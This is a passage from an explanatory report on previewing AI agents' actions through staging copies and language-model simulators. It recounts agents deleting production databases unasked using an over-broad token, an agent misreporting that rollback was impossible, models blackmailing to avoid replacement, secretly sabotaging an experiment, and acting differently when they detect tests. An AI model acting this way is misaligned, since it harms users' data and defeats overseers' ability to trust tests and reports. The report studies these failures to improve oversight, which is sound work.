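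According to Lemkin's posts in LatestLY, Replit also told him that it couldn't roll back the database and had destroyed all earlier versions. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. SaaStr attributes the wrong forecast partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. A user who trusted that forecast might have given up on data that could still be recovered.

Within days, Replit began rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the later arrangement, in which new applications start with a clean production database, the agent's changes go to a development database, and developers move them into production manually. This makes an accident like Lemkin's much less likely. However, a change can now work on a few tidy development records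 and fail on real customers' records, which couldn't happen when development and production shared a database. The trade is a good one because a failed migration is usually easier to deal with than a deleted database.

Separate environments help only if the agent's permissions are separate too. In April 2026, an agent working in staging deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The account comes mainly from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the founder, Crane, wrote after contacting lawyers and while the data still seemed lost. The hosting company, Railway, has confirmed the main technical facts.

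The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's account goes as follows:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging and found that its credentials didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses.
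4. The token also allowed every other operation on the account. The agent sent a single deletion request, and Railway deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds.

When Crane later asked the agent to explain itself, it said it had "guessed" that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. A model's explanation of its own behaviour may not describe the real cause. But if this one is roughly right, the failed prediction was the agent's untested belief about what the deletion would affect, since there was no preview of the deletion. Even an excellent staging copy of production would have made no difference, because the request went to Railway's live service with a token that worked on both environments.

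The failure was in permissions. With a token limited to staging, the same request could not have harmed production. Crane complains that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited in this way. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited, down to a single project and environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. In both accounts, the agent was given a task in staging, but its token didn't restrict it to staging.

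Railway's website and programming interface also handled deletions differently. A volume deleted through the website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. Someone who had first tried a deletion on the website would have wrongly expected the agent's deletion to be recoverable too. In Railway's *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a customer had asked for help after a similar deletion on 13 April, and an employee replied that the 48 hours applied only to the website. After the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour period for both.

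The deletion happened on 24 April. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened on Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put it on Saturday, the date of Crane's post.

Crane also wrote, wrongly, that the deletion had destroyed the backups and that the latest recoverable copy was three months old. According to Leib, Crane announced on the Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, and Railway's chief executive confirmed that the recovery took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable on the website. The rental companies still spent a Saturday without three months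 of reservations while customers arrived to collect cars.

### The case for staging

Staging is still good at catching faults that occur whenever the real software runs the real change. CrowdStrike's crash, for example, would probably have appeared on the first test machine to run the new rule. A separate development database would also have protected Lemkin's data. For the dormant accounts, a staging run would show whether the agent misreads "dormant", whether its commands work and whether it gets stuck halfway. Agents commonly fail in these ways, so a preview that catches such failures is useful even if it misses the invoices.

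Staging is weaker on rare data. Suppose that one account in 10,000 has a blank field that crashes the closing program. If staging contains a random sample of 1,000 accounts, the chance that it includes at least one such account is

$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 10\%$$

If about 100 of a production system's million accounts have a blank field, a staging copy would need a random sample of about 30,000 accounts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If someone invents the staging accounts instead, the chance depends on whether that person thought of blank fields, and it could easily be zero.

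Even if staging includes the blank field, the preview also has to use it. If an agent closes 50 ordinary accounts in a full copy of production, the preview won't show what happens to the account with the blank field. CrowdStrike's new tests use a specific value in every field of every rule type, which should work much better than waiting for such a value to turn up.

A closer copy also costs more. A staging system as large as production can cost nearly as much to run, and somebody has to update it whenever production changes. To reproduce Google's overload, staging would have needed a realistic number of programs restarting at the same moment. Few companies would pay for that before every job. AWS's validation adds only a few seconds, but AWS still lets users turn it off when they are in a hurry or when a false alarm is blocking their work.

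Copying production data is the obvious way to get realistic content, but it creates risks that invented data doesn't. More people can usually access staging than production, and staging is often less well protected. Agents may also have broad permissions there because people assume that nothing in staging matters. If the copy contains real email addresses and someone connects a mail service to make the test more realistic, the agent can email real customers.

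Even a dry run can expose sensitive data. HashiCorp warns that a saved Terraform plan contains the full configuration and stores sensitive values as plain text, including those that Terraform hides on screen. An operator who sends the file to a colleague for review, or gives it to an agent, may also be sharing passwords.

Companies can reduce the privacy risk by masking the data, or replacing names, addresses and other personal details with invented ones. But masking can also remove the irregularities that made the real data useful. For example, if a masking program puts a plausible address in every address field, including the blank ones, a test that would have crashed on a blank address will pass.

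A copied database can also be out of sync with the services connected to it. While PocketOS was running on its three-month-old backup, its newer customers were missing from the database but still existed in Stripe, the payment service, which kept billing them. A staging copy made from an old backup has the same problem if it connects to a billing system with current records. The agent may then spend the preview dealing with missing customer records, a problem it will never encounter in production.

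For the dormant accounts, the preview could reveal the 50 invoices by using a stand-in for the billing service, a small program that accepts the same requests and records them but sends nothing to customers. This would take less work than making a larger or fresher copy, which wouldn't reveal the invoices. The manager could see the amount of each invoice and decide whether to go ahead. However, the stand-in's replies would still be its programmer's guesses. If it answered "accepted" every time, the preview wouldn't show that the real billing service rejects invoices for customers without a postal address, leaving their accounts half closed.

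## When a language model predicts the outcome

A stand-in for the billing service returns made-up replies, but the rest of the staging copy is real software. When a language model is the simulator, every reply is made up. The agent can then try irreversible actions any number of times, but *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of simulated feedback for agents, warns that a confidently wrong simulator can be worse than having no simulator.

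### Trying actions in a simulator first

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built a system called WebDreamer for agents that use websites. At each step:

1. The agent proposes several actions. If it is shopping for a disk, it might click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box.
2. For each action, a language model describes how the page would change.
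3. A language model scores each description as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the system averages several scores per action.
4. The agent takes the highest-scoring action on the real site, reads the page that comes back and starts again.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* calls this pattern propose, simulate and score. *R-WoM* (2025) describes a longer version in which the simulator predicts several steps ahead for each candidate before the agent chooses.

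Gu and colleagues found that forecasting outcomes clearly helped the agent. With GPT-4o writing the forecasts and the scores, the agent's success rate rose from 17.6% to 23.6% on a set of copied websites. On two sets of about 100 tasks on live websites, it rose from 26% to 37% and from 20.2% to 25%. An agent that explored by actually clicking, then reset the site, did slightly better on the copied websites (26.2%), but it took about four times as long and can't reset a live site. Forecast quality also mattered, since success on the last set fell to 18.3% with a weaker model as the simulator, below the 20.2% achieved without lookahead.

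Later results are less impressive. Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, trained a simulator on more than a million records of real browsing. They tested ten lookahead set-ups, some using other simulators, on simple web tasks. The agent scored 64.3 without lookahead, and the set-ups changed that score by −0.5 to +3.2 points. They concluded that simulators are more valuable for producing training data than for lookahead.

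In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) eliminated forecasting errors by letting agents in games and robot tasks try actions in an exact clone of the environment. Most models, though not the GPT-5 family, did slightly worse on average with the clone than without it. An accurate forecast helps only if the agent requests it and acts on it sensibly, but some models hardly ever used the clone and others misread its results.

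### Predicting what a tool call changes

Language models do not simulate software very accurately. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, May 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments. Each model received the full state of the system before the call, the call itself and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and list every change to the stored data. The researchers ran the real code to get the right answers and accepted only exact matches.

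Simulators often have only a description and a transcript to work from, so this set-up was generous to the models. They were almost perfect when a call changed nothing, but when a call did change something, even the best model predicted the new state correctly only 23% of the time. Letting the models reason before answering raised the best score to just under 25%. A larger set, with 100 calls for each number of changes, shows where accuracy drops.

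| Changes made by the call | New state exactly right (range across seven models) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 3 | 0–30% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–24% |
| 12 | 0–10% |

The partial recovery at seven changes probably comes from repetitive calls. In the original benchmark, most of the large calls that models predicted correctly either made the same change many times, such as marking ten consecutive dates as blocked, or copied new values straight from the call into one record. A model might therefore predict 50 identical account status changes quite well but miss the invoice and cancelled subscription that come with each closure.

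Exact matching is strict, but that doesn't explain most of the errors. Qwen3.5 did fail one login task only because it got a time wrong by 34 seconds, after predicting the other four changes correctly. But on the 250 calls in the original benchmark that changed three or more things, GPT-5.4 predicted just 48 of the new states correctly, or 19%. About 57 of its 202 failures involved a time or another value generated during the run, and counting all of those as correct would raise its score only to 42%.

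In one of the stranger errors, the prompt listed task T-002 as "in progress", and the call was to mark it as completed. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted an error message saying the task was already completed, and no change to the data. The real tool marked the task as completed. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model's general knowledge of task software, which often blocks a second completion, outweighed the status in the prompt. On the same call, Gemini predicted a refusal because of an unmet dependency, and MiniMax-M2.7 predicted that the task didn't exist.

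Models also invented rules. Given a valid request to add three wildlife observations, three models predicted that the tool would reject ordinary latitudes such as 38.75. A fourth predicted that the tool would reject the observations as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart.

The most worrying errors in a preview are those that don't show up in the tool's reply. When a call changed three or more things and the model predicted the resulting state incorrectly, four of the seven models still got the reply exactly right in 50% to 64% of cases. A manager could read "Account closed" in both the simulated transcript and the live run, even if the simulator had missed half of what the closure did.

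Newer models may well do better, and special training helps a little. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained for this job scored 45.3% on the whole benchmark, against 42.3% for the best of the seven models. It was also nearly always wrong on calls with five changes.

### Faults that appear only later

A forecast can correctly predict every step of a plan and still give no warning that the plan is bad. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, June 2026) studied plans for a kitchen robot. In a typical bad plan, the robot cuts raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, then slices salad on the same unwashed board. Every step works, but the salad is contaminated and nothing the robot does afterwards can fix it. The paper calls this a latent failure, a failure that doesn't block any step when it happens. An immediate failure, such as trying to chop without holding a knife, stops the robot at once.

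Six models each wrote plans for 100 recipes. A program with hand-checked rules for 77 actions and 262 objects then executed the plans and tracked hidden conditions such as contamination. Depending on the model, 29% to 56% of the plans contained a latent failure, and 20% to 45% contained an irreversible one.

Feedback after each step made latent failures more common. When GPT-5.4 wrote the whole plan at once, it averaged 1.75 immediate and 1.11 latent failures per plan. When it received a status update after every action, immediate failures fell to 0.06, but latent failures rose to 1.98. The updates didn't reveal contamination, and the extra steps the model took to recover from blocked actions created more chances for it. A simulator that returns only the next tool result would also miss latent failures, even if every result were correct. For example, closing an account with a refund on its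 way would appear to succeed, but the refund would bounce a week later.

Lu and colleagues also had the models act as their own simulators. Before each action, the model had to predict the change in state, check for hazards and revise the action if necessary. This cut latent failures by 69% for GPT-5.4 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Checking for hazards helped GPT-5.4 more than tracking the state did. It averaged 1.13 latent failures per plan with state tracking alone, 0.55 with hazard checks alone, and 0.34 with both. So it's better to ask a simulator "does any customer lose money?" than "what happens next?" The researchers presumably knew which hazards the kitchen contained when they wrote the prompt, so the method may work less well on hazards nobody has thought of.

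### Forecasts of many steps

A simulated preview of a whole task feeds each invented result into the next step. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that a 20-step forecast is wholly right is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

Actual accuracy may be lower than 95%. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict command-line output and counted a prediction as correct if it had the same meaning as the real output. Training raised accuracy from 69.9% to 78.3%. At 78.3%, a five-step forecast would be entirely correct 29% of the time and a 20-step forecast less than 1% of the time.

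A forecast doesn't have to be wholly right to be useful, though. An error in the wording of a page rarely matters. If only four of the 20 steps affect the decision, the chance that all four are right is 81%. Errors may also cluster. A simulator that is right on 95% of steps could still get 95% of its forecasts wholly right, if all its errors fell in the other 5%. In an average over many tasks, errors in opposite directions can also cancel.

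Long forecasts can also be less accurate than the simple calculation implies. *EnvSimBench* gave the model the true state before every call, but a simulator in a long preview has to build on its own earlier output, including any mistakes. An agent in a live run can often correct a wrong belief by looking again, but in a preview the simulator also invents the result of the second look, which may well agree with the first.

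Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, give a standard bound on the damage. If $\delta$ is the simulator's error on one step, the value lost by planning with it is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much a result counts if it comes one step later. Roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ future steps matter, so $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to about 20 steps and multiplies the error by 400. Doubling the number of steps quadruples the bound, because there are twice as many places for an error and each error can spoil twice as many later steps. This is a worst case, and the researchers use it to motivate their design rather than to predict its performance. Their agent collects facts from earlier real runs, such as the location of a hole in the ice in a game, and gives them to the simulator. It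 scored higher than agents that searched ahead without such facts.

The safest way to stop prediction errors from building up is to check the real environment often. Gu and colleagues found that WebDreamer, which sees the real page after every action, worked best when it looked only one step ahead. But because the agent acts after each prediction, nobody can review the whole task beforehand.

### Simulated customers

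If a job involves talking to people, the simulator has to simulate them too. The widely used benchmark τ-bench tests customer-service agents with a language model playing the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated customers on the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, using the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, and reached 77.8% with some.

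The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. When GPT-4o played the customer, it wrote short messages in only 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for people, and was polite in 49%, compared with 15% for people. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once. Asking a model to behave more like the people in the study made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Real customers may differ even more from the simulators, since the people in the study were paid participants playing a role.

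A simulated customer who is too helpful can completely hide an agent's fault. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes one who gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the step the task was meant to test. The agent's score often stays the same. In a preview of a job where the agent phones customers before closing their accounts, an agent that never checks who it is speaking to could pass if the simulated customer gave identifying details unprompted.

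Results also depend on which model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only that model moved the agent's success rate on shopping tasks from 67% to 75.9%. The paper also compared simulated customers with people on 18 tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded with 39% of American participants on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs, and with 30.8% on tasks it had never completed in simulation.

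The second gap partly results from how the researchers chose the tasks. They picked these because all five simulated runs had failed, but some of those failures were probably bad luck, and more runs might have produced some successes. The overall averages were close, at 50% for simulated customers (because of how the tasks were chosen) and 45.2% for Americans, so large errors on individual tasks mostly cancelled. The overall average also doesn't show that the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that a test with one simulated customer could not have revealed.

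### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the best of several forecasts introduces another error, even if the simulator has no bias. Suppose an agent writes ten plans for closing the dormant accounts, and the simulator forecasts the number of complaints from each. Every plan would really cause 20 complaints. The simulator's errors are normally distributed and average zero, with a standard deviation of 4. The agent recommends the plan with the lowest forecast. On average, the most extreme of ten such errors in a given direction is

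$$E[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_{10})] \approx 1.54$$

standard deviations from zero, so the winning plan's forecast is about 14 complaints. The manager expects 14 and gets 20.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The plan with the best forecast is likely to be one whose forecast was too optimistic. The overestimate grows with the number of plans considered, from about 0.85 standard deviations with three plans to about 2.5 with a hundred.

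If the plans really differ, part of the winner's advantage is genuine. Let $\sigma_q^2$ be the variance in the plans' true quality and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the simulator's errors. If both are normally distributed, the share of the apparent advantage that should survive in the live run is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of it remains. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting forecasts in this way before relying on them. Averaging repeated simulations, as WebDreamer does, also reduces random errors, and averaging four independent simulations halves their standard deviation. Averaging doesn't correct a mistake that the simulator makes every time.

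### Whether it is enough to rank plans correctly

When choosing between plans, the exact forecasts don't matter as long as the best plan ranks first. If the simulator underestimates complaints by six for every plan, the order stays the same. If its errors are random and equally large for every plan, the plan with the best forecast is still the best choice, although its result will probably be worse than forecast.

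This is a good defence of WebDreamer, which only has to choose what to click next, but it works less well for a preview because the manager can also choose to do nothing. If the manager would accept 15 complaints but not 20, a forecast of 14 for a plan that would cause 20 leads to the wrong decision, even if the agent has ranked all ten plans correctly.

Ranking plans by their predicted outcomes fails when the prediction errors favour the harmful plan. Suppose plan A closes all 50 accounts immediately, while plan B first asks the payment service whether each customer is owed a refund. Four customers are owed refunds and would lose them under plan A. A simulator that predicts a clean success for every closure will forecast the same result for both plans, except that B takes 50 more calls. The agent will choose A every time, however many simulations it averages. Any precaution will seem to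 add calls without any benefit, because the simulator never predicts the failures that the precaution would prevent.

Xiao and colleagues report that their simulator, WebWorld, generates "overly optimistic outcomes that cater to the agent's action". Its training data may be part of the reason. When the researchers recorded agents carrying out set tasks, they kept only the successful runs and removed steps in which an action had no visible effect. *MLE-World* (2026), which predicts the results of machine-learning programs, keeps failed runs in its training data because a simulator trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where the forecast matters most.

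Errors in the opposite direction, like the invented refusals in *EnvSimBench*, can also favour a harmful plan. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the payment service will reject the question about refunds, plan B looks impossible. It's hard to tell how often simulators rank a harmful plan first, because the web-agent studies measured whether agents completed their tasks, and plan A does complete its task.

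A promising remedy is to actually run the options that the model rates highest. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a model to forecast the results of research proposals, runs a few of the top-rated ones and adds their outcomes to the records the model uses for its next forecasts. This tests the forecasts that the optimizer's curse distorts most. The method works for experiments that can safely fail, but the company can't close real accounts just to check a forecast. Instead, the company could run the two or three top-rated plans in a staging copy, if the copy includes the pending refunds.

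## Models that behave differently when they recognise a test

A staging copy with the right accounts and pending refunds can still mislead the manager if the agent works out that it is in a copy and takes more care than it would in production. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". Most of their work concerns safety tests of new models, but a preview is also a test, and is often easier for a model to recognise.

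### From a cue to a changed action

Four things are easy to confuse here. For the dormant accounts, they might look like this:

- *A cue.* Every customer's email address in the staging copy ends in "example.com".
- *Detection.* The model can tell the copy from the real system, as its internal state or its answer to a direct question shows.
- *A statement.* The model writes "this looks like a test environment" in its reasoning.
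- *A changed action.* The model asks about accounts that hold money, whereas in production it would close them without asking.

A preview is misleading only if the agent acts differently than it would in a live run. An agent can remark that it is in staging and still do exactly what it would do in production, or it can change its behaviour without mentioning tests.

A little algebra shows how detection and action combine. Suppose a model takes some harmful action with probability $h_{\text{test}}$ when it takes a run for a test and $h_{\text{real}}$ when it takes the run for real. Let $d$ be the share of previews that it recognises as tests, and $f$ the share of live runs that it mistakes for tests. Then

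$$\text{live rate} - \text{preview rate} = (d - f)\,(h_{\text{real}} - h_{\text{test}})$$

With $d$ = 80%, $f$ = 20%, $h_{\text{real}}$ = 10% and $h_{\text{test}}$ = 1%, the harmful action occurs in 2.8% of previews and 8.2% of live runs. The gap disappears if the model can't tell previews from live runs, or if it can but behaves the same in both. If the model behaves worse when it suspects a test, the preview will look worse than the live run.

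### Previews that announce themselves

People who run safety tests usually try to hide the test from the model, but ordinary previews are openly labelled. A plan mode tells the model that it may not edit anything yet, and a dry-run tool may put "dry run: 50 accounts would be closed" straight into the prompt. The model is then almost certain to recognise the preview, so the preview's accuracy depends on whether the model acts differently as a result. This can happen without any intent to deceive. For example, an agent might skip a question about refunds during a dry run because no money is at stake.

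The closest experiments add a sentence to the prompt. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests, with and without such sentences. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests when nothing was added, 12.2% when told the situation was real, and 13.2% when told a grader would assess the response. The two cues are opposites, but both may have lowered compliance because they suggest that the answer matters.

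"Hypothetical" is probably the closest of the tested framings to "dry run". It barely changed average compliance, but raised it by 30 percentage points in one model, Qwen2-7B. In a separate test on 2,587 pairs of prompts, another small model's outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the same task was presented as hypothetical. If agents respond to dry-run labels this way, a labelled preview would make them look less careful than they are. However, these were small models answering single requests, so the results may not apply to a current agent halfway through a job.

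Some evidence suggests that telling a model it is being evaluated has less effect in agent tasks than in chat. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. When the model was told that it was being evaluated, the share of answers with the symbol rose from 5% to 94% on a set of harmful chat requests. On AgentHarm, where the model carries out harmful tasks with tools, it rose only from 0% to 6%. The announcement may have had less effect there, or the model may just not have learned to add the symbol in that kind of task.

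Cues can also be accidental. *Trilemma* (2026) studied how agents trade honesty against confidentiality. An agent could infer that its environment was simulated because the clock advanced with each tool call. Someone who cleaned up every name and email address in a staging copy could easily miss this cue.

### How well models detect a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 trajectories, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read them and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the person making the request seemed to have a genuine need. Each trajectory's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

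AUROC measures how well a model distinguishes test trajectories from real ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen test trajectory has a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The 12 models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest tested model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

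These scores partly measure which model wrote the trajectory. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions written by all six, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most realistic. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. A model can therefore seem good at detecting tests because the tests and the real sessions came from different writers. Replacing the last few messages with new ones from the judge didn't remove the effect. It is better to use real sessions from the judge's own model family, but an unreleased model has none of its own.

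Format also helps models detect tests. Nayan and colleagues separated format from purpose by using some tests written like casual chat and some real requests written like benchmark questions. On these prompts, Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance. Such a model would have few clues that a preview of a company's own job was a test, because the request is worded the same way in the preview and the live run.

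Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their scores are closer to an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself. A study from August 2026 looked for unprompted recognition inside the model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, worked with activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They took 16 pairs of prompts that were alike except that one mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. If $a(x)$ is the list of activations for prompt $x$ at some layer of the model, the average difference

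$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a(x_i^{\text{real}}) - a(x_i^{\text{test}})\right)$$

gives a direction from "test" towards "real". Measuring how far a new prompt's activations lie along this direction separated benchmark questions from real chats in all six open-weight models they tried, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge model found no sign of such awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and test-like activations on a prompt correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with mentions of testing in the answer. The judge's scores depended heavily on its instructions, so published rates of "awareness" in a model's text are hard to interpret without knowing what the judge was told. The judge scored about 3% to 6% of answers from the fully trained Olmo 3 models above zero when it used a scale of 0 to 3, but about 57% to 67%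 when it used a scale of 0 to 100.

A newer model can recognise tests more often while mentioning them less. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5, but identified evaluations much more often when asked afterwards (45.5%, up from 12.5%). IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* gives the same rates for mentions but reports that detection rose from 72% to 80%. Both cite Anthropic's report on the model, so they probably used different measures from it. Either way, someone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

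### Better behaviour in tests, and sometimes worse

The best-known evidence that models tend to behave better when they recognise a test comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers left the model only two real options, which were to accept its replacement or to blackmail an engineer over an affair. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96% of runs. In another version, the researchers asked the model to consider whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed 55% of the time when it concluded that the scenario was real and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was an evaluation, according to one of the researchers in thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that the model blackmailed "far more" when it stated that the deployment was real.

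This is a big difference, but the model's own statements determined which group each run was in. A run that was already heading towards blackmail may have been more likely to produce the words "this is real". Even the "real" runs had much less blackmail than the 96% in the main experiment. The question may have reduced blackmail, or the scenarios may have differed in other ways.

More recent work finds a similar pattern with smaller differences. *SayDo* (2026) had models control a simulated robot in hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, and the other two open-weight models also acted more safely when they suspected one. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) searched 1,680 runs and found that when models clearly stated that they were being tested, they usually refused the task or completed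 it safely. These findings are correlations too. Experiments that edit a model's reasoning give better evidence of causation, because the researchers choose which runs to change. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes tests in which removing awareness from the reasoning made covert harmful behaviour more common and inserting it made that behaviour less common.

Models don't always act more carefully when they suspect a test. One model in *SayDo* wrote that it was in a "simulated eval" where the correct response might be to refuse, but decided that the test probably called for pouring the liquid, and poured it. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes a run in which GLM 5.2 concluded that it was in an artificial test of its capabilities and then tried methods outside the scope of its task. In such cases, the formula's second bracket is negative.

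In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 20 trials in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an AI experiment it had been told to run. The model secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 trials where it wrote that it might be in an evaluation, and in 4 of the other 8. The samples are far too small to show a difference, but they don't support the idea that the model misbehaved only because it thought the situation wasn't real. A mention of a test in the transcript is therefore not a good reason for a manager to dismiss alarming behaviour in a preview.

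### Why deleting the words may change little

Two other findings seem to conflict. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues changed a model's test behaviour by altering its activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that whether a model says it is being tested makes little difference to how it behaves.

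Hua and colleagues trained a model to write Python type hints during evaluations but not in real use. Type hints are optional labels that show what kind of data a program expects. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the model treated any work for a certain fictional evaluation company as a test. Hua and colleagues then shifted the model's activations towards "real use", along a direction made from pairs of prompts like those in the formula above. This made the model behave more like it did in real use, even though the prompt still contained the test cue.

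Knecht and colleagues changed the text instead. Heidari and colleagues report that Knecht's team compared answers from ordinary open-weight reasoning models with and without statements about testing, and also wrote such statements into the models' reasoning. The answers differed little in either case.

Both results can be true, because deleting a sentence about a test doesn't delete whatever led the model to write it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams showed this in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, using models trained on the type-hint behaviour. They regenerated parts of the reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller model used them 65.3 points more often.

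*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a model's written remarks about being tested contribute to its refusals. The researchers found neurons in the reasoning model QwQ-32B whose activity changed while it wrote about being tested, and fixed them at their usual level for other text. The model then almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests. Even on questions where the model had never mentioned a test, refusals fell from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% when the researchers fixed randomly chosen neurons. The loss of the remarks about tests explained only 4% to 10% of the overall fall in refusals.

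But about half of the fall came from a direct effect of those neurons on refusal, unrelated to recognising a test. This is a problem for experiments that alter activations and then attribute the change in safety to test awareness. Hobbhahn mentions one in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features for fake or suspicious content made the model talk less about evaluations and misbehave more. Those features may also help the model avoid misbehaving in real use. This objection applies less to Hua and colleagues' result, since type hints have little to do with refusing. However, they had trained their model to behave differently in tests, so their experiment shows that such a difference can be reversed, but not how often one arises naturally.

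The blackmail result fits with both. The statement "this is real" may have marked the runs in which Claude Opus 4 treated the scenario as real, even if writing the words had no effect. The models and tasks also differ. Heidari and colleagues cite work by Aranguri and Bloom in which statements about testing did increase refusals in the model Kimi K2.5, so Knecht and colleagues' finding probably doesn't hold for every model. Searching a preview's transcript for words like "test" is therefore a poor check, because an agent may recognise the preview without writing them, or write them often and still do the same thing live.

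### Software that behaves well under inspection

An agent can act identically in a preview and a live run but still get different results if the software it deals with can detect the preview. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. In a laboratory test, the car stands on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 notice to the company, the software checked signs such as steering position, speed, running time and air pressure. If they matched a test, it ran the full emissions controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

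The laboratory measured the exhaust correctly, and repeating the test would have given the same reassuring result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

The same trick works on transaction previews. In 2023, the wallet company ZenGo described how a malicious program on the Ethereum network could detect that a wallet was only simulating a transaction. Such a program can look up the address of whoever is producing the current block of transactions, and some simulators set that address to zeros because no real block existed yet. The program could check for the zeros, pay the user in the simulation and take the user's money in the live run. Unlike in the wallet theft described earlier, refreshing the preview wouldn't help, because it would show the same false payment every time.

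Wallets can fill in a realistic address, but that removes only one cue. Malicious software has long checked for signs of a virtual machine, or waited until an inspection was likely to be over. If an agent installs a package that does nothing harmful without a network connection, a system like Caper, which switches the network off, won't detect the problem. A company previewing changes to its own account system has little reason to worry about this, but it matters much more when the agent installs strangers' code or visits strangers' websites.

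### More realistic previews

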